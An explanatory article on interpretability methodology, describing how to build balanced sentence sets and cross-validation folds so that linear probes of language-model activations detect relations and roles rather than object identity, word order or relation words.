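# Controlling for object identity when probing language-model representations of relations

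## How can a probe mistake words for a relation?

Probing is a way to find out what information a neural network holds about its input. A researcher runs texts through a language model, records the intermediate numbers it computes, and trains a simple classifier, the probe, to predict some property of each text from those numbers. The property may be a part of speech, a sentiment, or a relation between two or more objects, such as "in", "on", "chases" or "is the capital of". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, counts probing classifiers among the most widely used tools in the field.

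A sentence about a relation also names the related objects, and certain objects tend to appear in certain relations, such as coffee in cups and cups on tables. A probe can therefore identify the relation from object identity alone, meaning which objects or words are present, regardless of how they relate. Its accuracy doesn't show whether it used object identity or detected the relation itself.

### Tokens, layers and activations

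A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) called an embedding for each token, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector the model computes for one token at one layer is called an activation. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) worked with four models. The smallest has 12 layers and 768 numbers per activation, and the largest has 36 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation.

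In a transformer, the architecture of these models, a layer adds something to the vector that it receives and keeps the rest. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream: the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all layers so far. In the notation of *From Directions to Cones* (2025), token $i$ has the activation $x_i^{(l)}$ at the start of layer $l$, and the layer makes two additions:

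$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \text{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)})$$

The attention term depends on token $i$ and all tokens before it, so this is where information moves from one word to another. The MLP, a small neural network, works on one token at a time.

The additions can carry word identity into the activations a relation probe reads in two ways. First, the embedding, which depends only on the token, is in the sum from the start, and Elhage and colleagues point out that information persists there unless a later layer deletes it. Second, attention carries information forward, so the activation at the full stop of "The coin is in the box." may contain traces of "coin" and "box". How easily a linear probe can recover a token's identity varies with depth. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language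 Models* (2026) reports very good recovery in the earliest layers, the worst around the middle of the network, and a partial return later on. Probing the middle layers is therefore somewhat safer, but token identity is still partly recoverable there.

### Training and scoring a probe

The researcher collects sentences, labels each one with the property of interest, and saves one activation $h$ per sentence, often that of the last token. The model's own weights stay frozen throughout. A linear probe with two labels computes

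$$s = w \cdot h + b,$$

which means that it multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. If $s$ is positive the prediction is, say, "in"; if negative, "on". Training consists of finding a good $w$ and $b$. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) does this by ridge regression, which looks for the weights with the smallest squared error plus a penalty on large weights. With the training activations as the rows of a matrix $X$ and the labels in $Y$, there is an exact solution, $W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. One thing that the study trained its probes to predict, incidentally, was the base form of a word ("walk" for "walked"). A method that can have word identity as its target can also pick it up by accident.

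A probe's score is its accuracy on sentences absent from its training data. Researchers usually compare it with chance level, the accuracy of guessing, which is 50% when two labels are equally frequent. They often prefer linear probes because a more powerful classifier can memorise surface patterns and so reach a high score that has little to do with the model. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) writes the score as a function of the probe, the model, the model's training data, and the dataset used to train and test the probe. For relations, most problems start with the composition of that last dataset. Belinkov noted that hardly anyone had studied how its size and composition affect the score.

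### Relations, roles and fillers

In "The lawyer saved the author", the lawyer is the agent, who performs the action, and the author is the patient, to whom it is done. Agent and patient are roles in the relation, and the lawyer and the author are their fillers. "The author saved the lawyer" has the same relation and fillers, but the fillers have swapped roles. The role-filler binding is the information about which filler is in which role. It can stay the same when the grammar changes. "The author was saved by the lawyer" reverses the order of the nouns, but the lawyer is still the agent. Spatial relations also have roles. In "The coin is in the box", the coin is the content and the box is the container.

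A probe "for a relation" may predict which relation holds ("in" or "on"), or it may predict which participant fills which role in a relation that stays the same across examples. In both cases, the words alone can give away the answer. For example, readers can tell who did the eating in "The man ate the sandwich" without relying on grammar. In *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*, Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022) found that the grammatical cues to the subject were redundant in a majority of simple clauses across languages. Denning and colleagues criticize earlier demonstrations that models encode agent and patient because they often relied on natural text, which probably contains few sentences whose words don't reveal the roles. They therefore used sentences in which either party could plausibly perform the action.

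### The same procedure on brain scans

*Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) traces probing to brain-decoding studies of the early 2000s, and several groups applied the idea to artificial networks around 2016. A functional MRI scan divides the brain into small volumes called voxels and gives a number for each that reflects local activity. Pattern decoding uses a vector of these numbers in place of $h$. As in probing, researchers train a classifier on some trials, test it on others, and compare the results with chance. Pattern decoding also has the same problem. If cups always go with "in" and tables with "on", a classifier can separate "in" from "on" using a brain region that responds differently to cups and tables.

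A related technique, representational similarity analysis, needs no classifier. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe a brain region or a computational model by the table of distances between its responses to a set of stimuli. For activations a common measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

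which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. One can then ask whether "The lawyer saved the author" lies closer to its passive paraphrase or to the sentence in which the two have changed places.

Shared words strongly affect the cosine between two activations. Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, took image captions of up to five sentences and replaced a single relation word, such as "on" with "beneath". In CLIP, a 2021 model that matches images with text, the activations for the original and edited captions had an average cosine of 0.992. Changing the colour of one object instead gave 0.943. The two captions were almost identical, so a cosine near 1 is weak evidence about anything except their shared words.

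### A perfect score from the nouns alone

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents containment differently from support, and writes several hundred sentences with "in" and as many with "on". The containers are always cups and boxes, and the supports are always tables and shelves.

| Sentence | Relation | Output of a rule that looks only at the nouns |
|---|---|---|
| The coin is in the cup. | in | in |
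| The key is in the box. | in | in |
| The coin is on the table. | on | on |
| The key is on the shelf. | on | on |

Suppose a dataset always uses "in" with cups and boxes and "on" with tables and shelves. A probe could then score 100% by using the object to choose the preposition, even if the prepositions were deleted from every sentence.

A linear probe can implement this rule without any trouble. Assume, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the activation contains a separate direction of length 1 for each noun present, all at right angles to one another. The weights

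$$w = e_{\text{cup}} + e_{\text{box}} - e_{\text{table}} - e_{\text{shelf}}$$

then give +1 for every "in" sentence and −1 for every "on" sentence. Ordinary precautions are of no use here. A random split into training and test sentences puts the same four nouns on both sides. More sentences of the same kind only confirm the rule, and the comparison with chance shows how far the probe is from guessing, when the question is how far it is from the nouns.

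In real datasets, the noun rarely predicts the relation perfectly, which makes the error harder to spot. If cups and boxes contain things in 90% of their sentences and support them in 10%, and tables and shelves do the reverse, a rule that guesses the relation from the noun alone scores 90%. A probe that scores 92% is then 42 points above chance but only 2 points above that rule.

A balanced stimulus set, in which every object occurs equally often under every relation, prevents a probe from predicting the relation from the nouns, but the probe can still use the words "in" and "on" themselves. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, trained probes on Llama 3.2 with sentences such as "The cup is above the table" and recovered the relations almost perfectly. But the sentence names its relation, so a text search for "above" would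 also find the label. Their probes took the last token before the full stop, so the information must have travelled there from the relation word. That is useful to know about the model, but the information is still about a word. They also studied how the directions for different relations are oriented relative to one another, which a text search could not do. At the relation word's own tokens, Garg and Shani's probe beat chance by 0.930 out of a possible 0.938. They take this to mean that the edited word is identifiable there, and make no claim about relational structure.

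One way to test how well words alone predict a property is to train a classifier on the text itself, without any activations. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) did this with weighted counts of words and word pairs for several commonly probed properties. For toxicity and for attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, this baseline reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. It did worse on sentiment, where meaning depends on how words combine, as in "not bad". In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026), a study of how mentally demanding a prompt is, the probe reached 90% against a chance level of 16.7%, but this result is less decisive than it seems because weighted word counts reached 73%.

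The remaining 17 points also need caution, because the probe may beat the word counts by having better information about words. Activations carry similarities between words that counts lack. For example, "mug" resembles "cup" in a model's embeddings, but the two are separate entries in a word count. When probing for relations, researchers can control the sentences, so it is better to build a dataset on which the words alone predict the relation no better than chance.

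### Words encoded, relation encoded, relation used

The weakest conclusion to draw from a high score is that the activations encode the words. A high score on the cup-and-table set supports only this conclusion, which is unsurprising because the model starts by putting an embedding of each word into the residual stream. A stronger conclusion is that the activations encode the relation, meaning that they differ systematically with how the objects are related when the objects themselves are the same. An even stronger conclusion is that the model uses this information to produce its output.

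"The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" contain exactly the same words but differ in who bit whom. Any rule based on word counts must give the same answer for both. If the task is to say whether the dog is the agent, that answer is right for one sentence and wrong for the other, so the rule scores exactly 50% on every such pair. Dogs bite men far more often than the reverse, so a probe that has learned to treat "dog" as the biter will do well on ordinary text but fail on the unusual reports for which someone would actually need it, such as one of a man biting a dog.

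Garg and Shani ran this kind of test on CLIP with 1,280 short captions and their reversals, such as "cat on mat" and "mat on cat". A probe told originals from reversals with 57.4% accuracy (95% confidence interval 53.5% to 61.0%). Word counts alone would give 50%, because a caption and its reversal contain the same words. Even that small margin may overstate how well CLIP represents the relation. The original order is usually more plausible, since cups are on tables more often than tables are on cups, and part of the signal may be plausibility. A probe could also use a noun's position without detecting its role, since "dog" comes first in "The dog bit the man" and second in "The man bit the dog". Passives such as "The man was bitten by the dog" help separate position from role, because "dog" comes second but the dog is still the one biting.

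A probe's accuracy can't show that the model uses a relation, even when the sentences are free of confounds. Belinkov calls this disconnect between probe and model a main limitation of the method. The probe is trained on the activations of an already trained model, so its success doesn't reveal whether the model's own predictions depend on what the probe found. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) gives an example from models that learned which shape goes with which noun. A linear probe recovered the shapes of the trained nouns with 99.2% accuracy, yet the models stayed at chance when they had to extend the pattern to new nouns. To test whether a model uses a relation, researchers have to intervene. When Tehenan and colleagues added a direction for a relation to the activations, the model's answer changed to match in 74.3% of cases.

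## How is a set of stimuli built so that its objects do not reveal the relation?

The cup-and-table set failed because its nouns gave the relation away. That is a fault in the sentences themselves, so a researcher can check for it before running any model. The measure to use is mutual information. Let $R$ be the relation label of a sentence and $X$ some fact about its objects. Then

$$I(R;X) = \sum_{x,r} p(x,r)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,r)}{p(x)\,p(r)}$$

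is the number of bits by which learning $X$ reduces the uncertainty about $R$. It is zero exactly when learning $X$ changes none of the probabilities. If the labels are equally frequent to begin with, zero means that the objects leave every label equally likely, and no rule that looks only at $X$ can beat chance. In the set where cups and boxes always went with "in", the container or support carried 1 bit, which is all there is to know about a two-way label. With the milder 90-to-10 association it still carried 0.53 bits.

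### Single words, pairs, and words in positions

How the stimuli should be balanced depends on what $X$ stands for. Suppose $X$ is the presence of a single noun and the stimuli are "The coin is in the cup", "The key is in the box", "The coin is on the box" and "The key is on the cup". Each noun occurs once with "in" and once with "on", so no single noun reveals the relation. But "coin" and "cup" occur together only with "in". A linear probe couldn't exploit this if the activation held only a separate direction for each noun. However, the model may also have features for particular combinations of words, and a nonlinear probe can compute the combination from the separate nouns. Each pair of nouns must therefore also occur equally often under both relations.

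Word order can still leak. "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat fled the dog" contain the same pair, but if the dog always comes first with "chased" and second with "fled", the first noun settles the verb. The strict condition therefore takes $X$ to be the ordered pair:

$$p(r \mid a \text{ first}, b \text{ second}) = p(r) \quad \text{for all } a, b, r.$$

If the ordered pair of nouns in a set of stimuli does not reveal the relation, then the unordered pair and the single nouns do not reveal it either, because the ordered pair already contains that information.

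There is no point in extending $X$ to the whole sentence, because readers could not work out the relation unless the sentence determined it. Every design therefore leaves some cue to the relation, and the designer chooses which.

### Ninety sentences

Suppose a stimulus set uses six objects (cup, book, lamp, box, ball, clock) and three relations ("above", "behind", "beside"). The objects form 30 ordered pairs, and putting each pair into each relation gives 90 sentences. Every object comes first in 5 sentences with each relation and second in another 5. Each ordered pair, such as lamp first and cup second, occurs exactly once with each relation, so the mutual information between the ordered pair and the relation label is zero. The best possible rule based only on the nouns therefore gets 30 of the 90 sentences right.

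Deleting individual sentences can easily break the balance. If someone deletes "The clock is behind the ball" because it sounds odd, a probe can learn that the clock followed by the ball rules out "behind". Deleting the other two sentences with that ordered pair fixes this.

The same construction works with pictures. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, photographed pairs of household objects in four relations each, which made 205 sets of four pictures. In about half of the sets, an object is on, under, left of or right of a table or chair. Some of these combinations are less common than others. Dogs are usually under tables, for example, so the researchers used treats to coax one onto a table. A model that always answers "on" gets 25% of these pictures right, so they also measured how often a model got all four pictures in a set right. The model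 that always answers "on" scores zero on that measure.

Tehenan and colleagues crossed objects and relations on a larger scale, using a list of 61 nouns, six spatial relations and a single template, "The X is [relation] the Y". They held out a tenth of the nouns for testing. (The list includes "lamp" twice. This doesn't disturb the balance, because the duplicate appears equally with all six relations, but it could have put the same word in both the training and test sets.) With this design, object identity can't explain why their probe did so well.

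### The relation word is still there

The relation word can explain a probe's success, because balancing the objects leaves that word in every sentence. In the set of 90, the mutual information between the label and the preposition is $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits, which is again the full entropy of the label.

Sentence length also carries information about the relation. In the six relations of Tehenan and colleagues, "above", "below" and "behind" are one word long, "in front of" is three, and "to the left of" and "to the right of" are four. If every noun were a single token, a rule that only counted words could sort the sentences into three groups and guess within each. It would be right half the time, compared with 16.7% for random guessing. A probe that reads the end of the sentence might be able to use sentence length, since transformers generally have some information about a token's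 position.

One way to control for the relation word is to express each relation in several ways and hold one of them out of training. For containment, the training sentences could say that the coin is in the box and that the box contains the coin, and the test sentences that the coin lies inside the box. For support, they could use "is on" and "supports", with "lies on top of" held out. Detecting the word "contains" then doesn't help a probe on the test sentences. This control is weaker when the wordings resemble each other. "Inside" is close to "in" in a model's embeddings, and "on top of" includes "on", so a probe could succeed on the held-out wording through word similarity. It is better to hold out wordings that share no words with the training sentences and that reverse the order of the nouns.

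A more thorough solution is to change the question. If the probe has to say which object is higher, the researcher can use "above" and "below" equally often under both answers:

- The cup is higher: "The cup is above the box", "The box is below the cup".
- The box is higher: "The box is above the cup", "The cup is below the box".

Here neither the preposition nor the first noun carries any information by itself. In *AnaLog*, Ryb, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) built 24,000 test items around such converse wordings, using spatial pairs like above and below and comparative pairs like stronger and weaker. Each item has a premise and a hypothesis, and is labelled by whether the hypothesis follows. They balanced the labels, logical connectives and kinds of predicate in the training and test data, then scrambled the words. Accuracy on scrambled text should be 50%, but probes still reached about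 60%. The examples suggest one reason, which is that a hypothesis about who is older never follows from a premise about left and right, and a probe can detect this mismatch without word order. A researcher should therefore test the finished set for such leaks, even if it was carefully balanced.

### What each design fixes and what it leaves

Most stimulus sets for relations use one of four designs or combine several.

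| Design | Example | Stays the same | Changes | Remaining cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap agent and patient | "The doctor helped the lawyer" / "The lawyer helped the doctor" | All words, construction | Who fills which role | Noun order, plausibility |
| Keep the nouns, change the verb or preposition | "The cup is above the box" / "The cup is behind the box" | Both nouns and their order | The relation | The relation word, its length and frequency |
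| Converse wordings | "The cup is above the box" / "The box is below the cup" | The nouns and the situation | Noun order and relation word | First noun and relation word in combination |
| Earlier context sets the relation | A description of a scene, then "Is the cup to the left or right of the box?" | Every word of the question | The scene | The wording of the description |

Of these, only swapping keeps all the same words. *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles* (2024) compared three ways of spoiling a sentence: swapping the two participants, replacing one of them with another noun, and changing the verb. It measured how much each change raised the models' surprisal, which is higher when a model gives a word a lower probability. Swapping had a smaller effect than replacing a noun, and changing the verb had by far the largest. GPT-2 small, a 2019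 model, didn't react to the swap at all. Replacing a noun or verb introduces new words, and a model can react to those even if it doesn't distinguish who does what. A study that used such replacements to test for sensitivity to roles would overestimate the model.

Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings*, combined swaps with converse wordings. The premise "The woman is more cheerful than the man" entails "The man is less cheerful than the woman" and contradicts "The woman is less cheerful than the man". The two candidates contain the same words, so the presence of "less" doesn't show which one follows. On the simplest items, which only reorder the words of the premise, a classifier with averaged word vectors had to score at chance because averaging discards word order, and it scored 50.0%.

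The design with an earlier context best removes the relation word, at least at the position being probed. *Who Is Left of Whom?* (Song, Paperno and Gatt, 2026) gave models a scene with two or three coloured shapes, as a picture or a description, and then asked about two of them. Six colours and six shapes were combined to make 36 kinds of object. Each of the two datasets has 4,968 questions, and left, right, above and below are each the answer to 1,242 of them. Matched pairs were made either by swapping the objects' places in the scene and keeping the question, or by keeping the scene and asking about B relative to A instead of A relative to B. Both changes reverse the correct answer.

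The order in which a description mentions the objects could have revealed the relation, because the object on the left tends to come first. Song and colleagues therefore wrote every description twice, once from left to right and once from right to left (or from top to bottom and from bottom to top). The matched pairs also made it possible to detect models that weren't answering the question. On the synthetic scenes, several versions of the language model Vicuna scored 50% by nearly always answering "left" or "above", but 0% when both members of a pair had to be right.

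*Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses two contexts that describe the same relational structure with different sets of names. Experiments that splice together activations from the two contexts support the view that the models represent relational structure separately from the identity of the entities. This design complements those that change only the relation. Such designs can show that activations are sensitive to the relation, but the model could still encode it differently for each pair of names. Testing whether it uses the same code for different names requires changing the names.

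### Role, position and voice

Role-swapped pairs need both active and passive sentences, or noun position will reveal the agent. In *Decoding words during sentence production*, people with electrodes on the surface of the brain described pictures aloud in both voices, using passives such as "Frankenstein is being hit by Dracula". In the part of the cortex that controls speech movements, activity for the words followed the order of speaking in passives as well as actives. With only active sentences, where the agent comes first, this pattern could have been mistaken for a preference for agents.

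Combining each role assignment with each voice gives four sentences. Let $p = 1$ if the doctor comes first and 0 otherwise, and let $v = 1$ if the sentence is passive and 0 if it is active. The last column uses a simple rule explained below.

| Sentence | $p$ | $v$ | Is the doctor the agent? | Answer of the rule $p + v - 0.5 > 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor helped the lawyer. | 1 | 0 | yes | yes |
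| The lawyer helped the doctor. | 0 | 0 | no | no |
| The lawyer was helped by the doctor. | 0 | 1 | yes | yes |
| The doctor was helped by the lawyer. | 1 | 1 | no | yes (wrong) |

The doctor is the agent in one of the two sentences where he comes first, and in one of the two passives. So position alone gives 50%, and so does voice alone. Together they determine the answer, and it matters whether a linear probe can combine them. Suppose that it computes a score $s = \alpha p + \beta v + b$ and answers "yes" when the score is positive. To get all four sentences right it needs

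$$\alpha + b > 0, \qquad b \le 0, \qquad \beta + b > 0, \qquad \alpha + \beta + b \le 0.$$

Adding the two conditions for "yes" gives $\alpha + \beta + 2b > 0$, and adding the two for "no" gives $\alpha + \beta + 2b \le 0$. These can't both be true, so no linear rule on position and voice classifies all four sentences correctly.

The rule in the table, with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ and $b = -0.5$, still gets three of the four sentences right and fails only on the last. A probe can therefore score 75% without any information about roles, using one signal for "doctor first" and another for "passive". On a perfectly balanced set, a probe fitted by least squares would not find this rule, because its best weights are all zero. But if the last type of sentence is even slightly rarer than the others in the training data, the least-squares solution gets the other three types right and that one wrong,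 which is 75% on a balanced test. If that type is slightly too common, the solution gets only that type right and scores 25%. A score of 75% is therefore a reason to suspect the surface features first and to compare the probe with a baseline trained on position and voice alone.

The same arithmetic applies to the cup and the box. Whether the sentence contains "below" plays the role that "passive" did, so a linear rule based on the first noun and the preposition can identify the higher object at most 75% of the time.

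If a linear probe scores 100% on the four types, the model has combined position and voice somewhere, because separate signals for the two can't be added up to give the answer. The combined signal may still not represent a role. With two constructions, "agent" means the same as "first in an active or second in a passive", and a model could compute that without treating the doctor as the one who acts. Denning and colleagues pointed out a version of this shortcut for sentence pairs, where two sentences have the same meaning if their nouns are in opposite orders and only one of them contains "by". They then used 12 constructions, including clefts like "It was the man who gave the woman the milk", to make such shortcuts harder.

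### Choosing the words

Swapping only works if both versions make sense. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) used a list of agent–patient reversals as a control for word order in Llama 3.2. The pairs include "The lion hunted the zebra" and "The zebra hunted the lion", and "The doctor examined the patient" and its reverse. In nearly every pair, the ordinary version comes first. That may be harmless when checking whether word order affects the activations at all, but a probe trained to tell the first column from the second could succeed by detecting which sentences are odd. Garg and Shani's reversed captions had the same weakness.

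The standard method is to use reversible verbs, such as "help", "follow" and "call", which describe actions that either participant could plausibly do to the other. *The role of the l-IPS*, a brain-stimulation study, traces the idea to research on aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. A patient who has lost the grammar can still interpret "The ball was kicked by the boy" correctly, because a ball can't kick a boy. But some patients exchange the roles in reversible sentences, and in a large group of patients this error was associated with damage to the left temporo-parietal cortex.

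Nouns tend to suggest roles even on their own. *Syntax and Semantics Meet in the "Middle"* (2023) pairs sentences in which the noun determines the role, such as "This vase breaks easily" (the vase is affected) and "This nurse works swiftly" (the nurse acts), with frames that override it. For example, "Something hires the nurse swiftly" makes the nurse the patient. The frames with "something" are useful for objects that have no natural partner to swap with. For agent and patient, it is simpler to use only people. *Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations* (Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues, 2018) did this with a sentence generator whose vocabulary contained only human nouns and verbs that accept any of them. Fourteen nouns and verbs were enough for thousands of sentences, such as "the student called the man". Averaged word vectors, which contain no word order, identified the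 agent with 51.3% accuracy, so the words alone revealed almost nothing about who the agent was. In an earlier test of word order on natural sentences, which the paper cites for comparison, averaged word vectors had reached 70%.

Even when both objects are people, one arrangement of roles can be more likely than the other. For example, doctors treat lawyers more often than lawyers treat doctors. A researcher can ask readers to rate the plausibility of both versions of each sentence and drop the pairs whose ratings differ too much, or compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the two versions. The second check is cheaper and arguably more relevant, since the model's own expectations could affect its activations, but a model's probabilities also reflect how common the words are.

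Ryb and colleagues used the most common first names in the United States, reasoning that rare words could disrupt the models and that names carry less meaning than common nouns. Their common nouns all begin with a consonant, so "a" fits every one and the article provides no clues. In a crossed set, noun frequency can't predict the relation because every noun occurs equally often with each relation. But the relation words may still differ in frequency. For example, "beneath" is much rarer than "on", so a probe that separates them may be detecting rarity.

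Finally, the nouns should be single tokens where possible. If "doctor" is one token and "anaesthetist" is four, it is unclear which of the four to read the activation from, and every later token shifts position. Tehenan and colleagues averaged over the tokens of longer names, which gives one vector per object but mixes activations from different positions. They also found that adding the direction for "in front of" changed the model's answer in only 62% of cases, against 100% for "above", and attributed this to the phrase spanning several tokens. That explanation is doubtful, because "to the left of" is longer still and reached 100%, whereas "behind" is a single word and reached only 5%.

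### Are the sentences too artificial?

A set of this kind contains unusual sentences, since people rarely write that a clock is above a book, and even more rarely that a book is above a clock. Models learn from ordinary text, so a critic can argue that a poor result on these sentences shows only that they are unfamiliar. To address this concern, Ettinger and colleagues used frequent words and allowed at most one relative clause per sentence.

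Denning and colleagues' main reply was that the sentences are meant to be unfamiliar. English speakers can understand a sentence they have never seen before, such as their example about a turquoise giraffe who recites a sonnet but does not forgive a flight attendant. A model that has composed the meaning from the words should likewise handle "the mouse chased the cat" as well as "the cat chased the mouse". If it handles only the usual version, it may have memorised what cats do. They add that several linguistic abilities of models looked solid on natural text but broke down on carefully built sentences.

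Dasgupta and colleagues found that InferSent, a sentence encoder from 2017, scored about 45% on a test set of their comparisons. When they retrained it on its usual data plus some of the comparisons, which made the data about 7% larger, it scored above 99% and did no worse on its original task. So the critic is right that the failure came from the training data and not from an inability to represent the difference. But the failure was real, because the encoder had learned to treat shared words as agreement. In its original data, sentence pairs with nearly the same words rarely contradicted each other. Ordinary test data has the same bias, so it would have hidden the failure.

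Stimuli can also be built from natural sentences. *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order* (2022) searches grammatically annotated text for verbs whose subject and object are both full nouns of the same number, and swaps the two nouns. Because the number matches, the verb form still fits. As a control, it also moved words by up to two places at random. On these shuffled sentences, probes fell almost to chance when the nouns were unusual for their roles, but kept their accuracy when the nouns were typical, because word meaning alone was enough. A set built by swapping has vocabulary and sentence structure as varied as real text, but the swapped sentence in each pair is usually less plausible than the original, which a person wrote.

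The objection applies far more to some sets than to others. Most role-swapped sets use reversible verbs, which keep both versions normal English, as in "The lawyer saved the author" and "The author saved the lawyer." Unfamiliarity can explain a low score, but not a high score on a balanced set, because it doesn't help a probe distinguish two equally unfamiliar sentences. After a low score, the researcher can compare the probability the model assigns to the sentences with the probability it assigns to ordinary sentences of the same length. If there is little difference, unfamiliarity is a poor explanation.

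## How should a probe be tested and compared on a balanced set?

Across a balanced set with two labels, a rule based only on the nouns gets half of the sentences right. But a probe is trained on one part of the set and tested on another, and a careless split can unbalance both parts. The choice of test sentences also affects what a high score means, because a probe may do well on nouns from the training sentences and fail on new ones.

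### What is new in the test sentences

Suppose that a probe has to distinguish containment from support. The researcher can hold out sentences, pairings, words or constructions.

| New in the test | Training examples | Test example | What a high score rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the sentence | The coin is in the box; the coin is on the box | The coin was in the box | Memory for individual sentences |
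| The pairing | Coin with box, key with cup | The coin is in the cup | Features specific to one pair of nouns |
| The words | Coins, keys, boxes, cups | The ring is in the drawer | A separate rule for each trained noun |
| The construction | "is in", "is on" | The box contains the coin | Detection of "in" and "on" |

A random split usually tests a probe only on new sentences about noun pairs it saw in training. The probe can pass by learning an unrelated rule for each pair, such as one for the coin and the box and another for the key and the cup. Holding out pairings prevents this, provided every noun occurs with both relations in training. Holding out words, as Tehenan and colleagues did, is stricter. It works less well if the new nouns resemble the old ones, so holding out a whole category, such as furniture, is safer.

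For roles, a new construction is especially informative because different shortcuts produce different scores. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on active sentences to detect whether the doctor is the agent, then tests it on passives. The agent always comes first in training and second in the test, so a probe that relies on noun order will score 0%, and one that relies on the role will score 100%. If the training set already contains both voices, the researcher can test on object clefts such as "It was the lawyer that the doctor helped", where the shortcut "the first noun is the agent unless the sentence contains 'by'" wrongly picks the lawyer.

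### Splitting a pair can push accuracy to zero

Researchers often use cross-validation to make better use of a small set. They divide the sentences into parts called folds, train the probe on all folds but one, test it on the remaining fold, and repeat until they have tested on every fold. With role-swapped pairs, holding out one sentence at a time can make a probe fail on every sentence, even though it leaves the most training data.

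In a simple example, a balanced set has four sentence pairs, each with different nouns, and a sentence's label depends on whether the alphabetically earlier noun is the agent. "The doctor helped the lawyer" gets the label A, and "The lawyer helped the doctor" gets B. We assume that the activations contain only word identity, so both sentences of pair $i$ have the same activation $e_i$, and that the four vectors $e_1, \dots, e_4$ have length 1 and are orthogonal. The probe is a simple linear one that assigns a test sentence to the class with the closer mean.

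If the researcher holds out the A sentence of the first pair, the class means are

$$m_A = \tfrac{1}{3}(e_2+e_3+e_4), \qquad m_B = \tfrac{1}{4}(e_1+e_2+e_3+e_4),$$

and the squared distances from the held-out activation $e_1$ are

$$\|e_1-m_A\|^2 = 1 + 3\cdot\tfrac{1}{9} \approx 1.33, \qquad \|e_1-m_B\|^2 = \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^2 + 3\cdot\tfrac{1}{16} = 0.75.$$

The sentence is closer to the wrong class, because its partner is still in the training data with the opposite label. The same happens with every other sentence, so the accuracy is 0%. With $n$ pairs the distances are $n/(n-1)$ and $(n-1)/n$, so the probe is wrong for any $n$. But the gap between them shrinks to roughly $2/n$, so in a large set with noisy activations the accuracy may be only a few points below chance.

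This effect can also hide a real signal. Suppose the activations also move by $+a$ along a separate direction for A and by $-a$ for B. The distance to the wrong class becomes $0.75 + 4a^2$, so the probe still gets every sentence wrong unless $a$ exceeds 0.38. If the researcher holds out both sentences of a pair together, the word vectors contribute equally to the two class means. Accuracy is then 50% without a role signal, because the distances are tied, and 100% with one, however small $a$ is.

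Subtracting each pair's average activation to remove the effect of the words makes matters worse if the pairs are still split between training and test. The two sentences of a pair then have activations $d_i$ and $-d_i$, so a probe trained on $-d_i$ with one label gives $d_i$ the other. This happens even when the differences are pure noise. Suppose each has length 1 and those from different pairs are at right angles. The squared distance from a held-out sentence is then 1.33 to the mean of its own class and 1.75 to the mean of the other, so the probe scores 100%.

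All members of a stimulus family therefore belong in the same fold. The equivalent mistake in medical research is to put recordings of one patient into both the training and the test data. *The NERVE-ML (neural engineering reproducibility and validity essentials for machine learning) checklist* cites a survey that found this mistake in many papers on diagnosis from EEG (recordings of electrical activity at the scalp). Their classifiers could recognise the patient instead of the disease. This error raises the score because all of a patient's recordings have the same diagnosis. Splitting a role-swapped pair lowers the score instead, because its two sentences have opposite labels.

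### What brain-imaging researchers advise

The same problem arose in brain imaging when researchers combined traditional counterbalancing with classifiers. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with four scanning runs, each containing one trial of condition A and one of condition B. A comes first in two runs and B in the other two. The scanner signal is 10 for the first trial in each run and 20 for the second, regardless of condition. Both conditions have a mean of 15, so a t-test correctly finds no difference, but a classifier trained on three runs and tested on the fourth gets every trial wrong.

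The confound cancels only across runs with opposite orders, so holding out one run leaves the other order in the majority, even though every run contains both A and B. A sentence set has the same weakness if half of its families are active and the other half passive. Holding out whole families keeps the words balanced, but it may leave unequal numbers of actives and passives, which unbalances noun order. Each test fold should contain equal numbers of actives and passives, or every family should include both voices.

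Görgen and colleagues tried two remedies. Randomising the order in each run gives an average accuracy of 50%, but a single experiment gives 0% with probability 3/8, 75% with probability 1/2 or 100% with probability 1/8. Holding out two runs with opposite orders gives exactly 50% every time.

Their general advice is to run the same analysis, with the same folds and classifier, on data whose correct result is known in advance. They recommend three kinds:

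- variables of the design, such as trial number;
- other measurements, such as reaction times;
- simulated data without any effect.

In their example, replacing the scanner signal with trial number gives 0% accuracy, which reveals the fault before anyone is scanned. A t-test on the reaction times would not have revealed it, because it is a different analysis.

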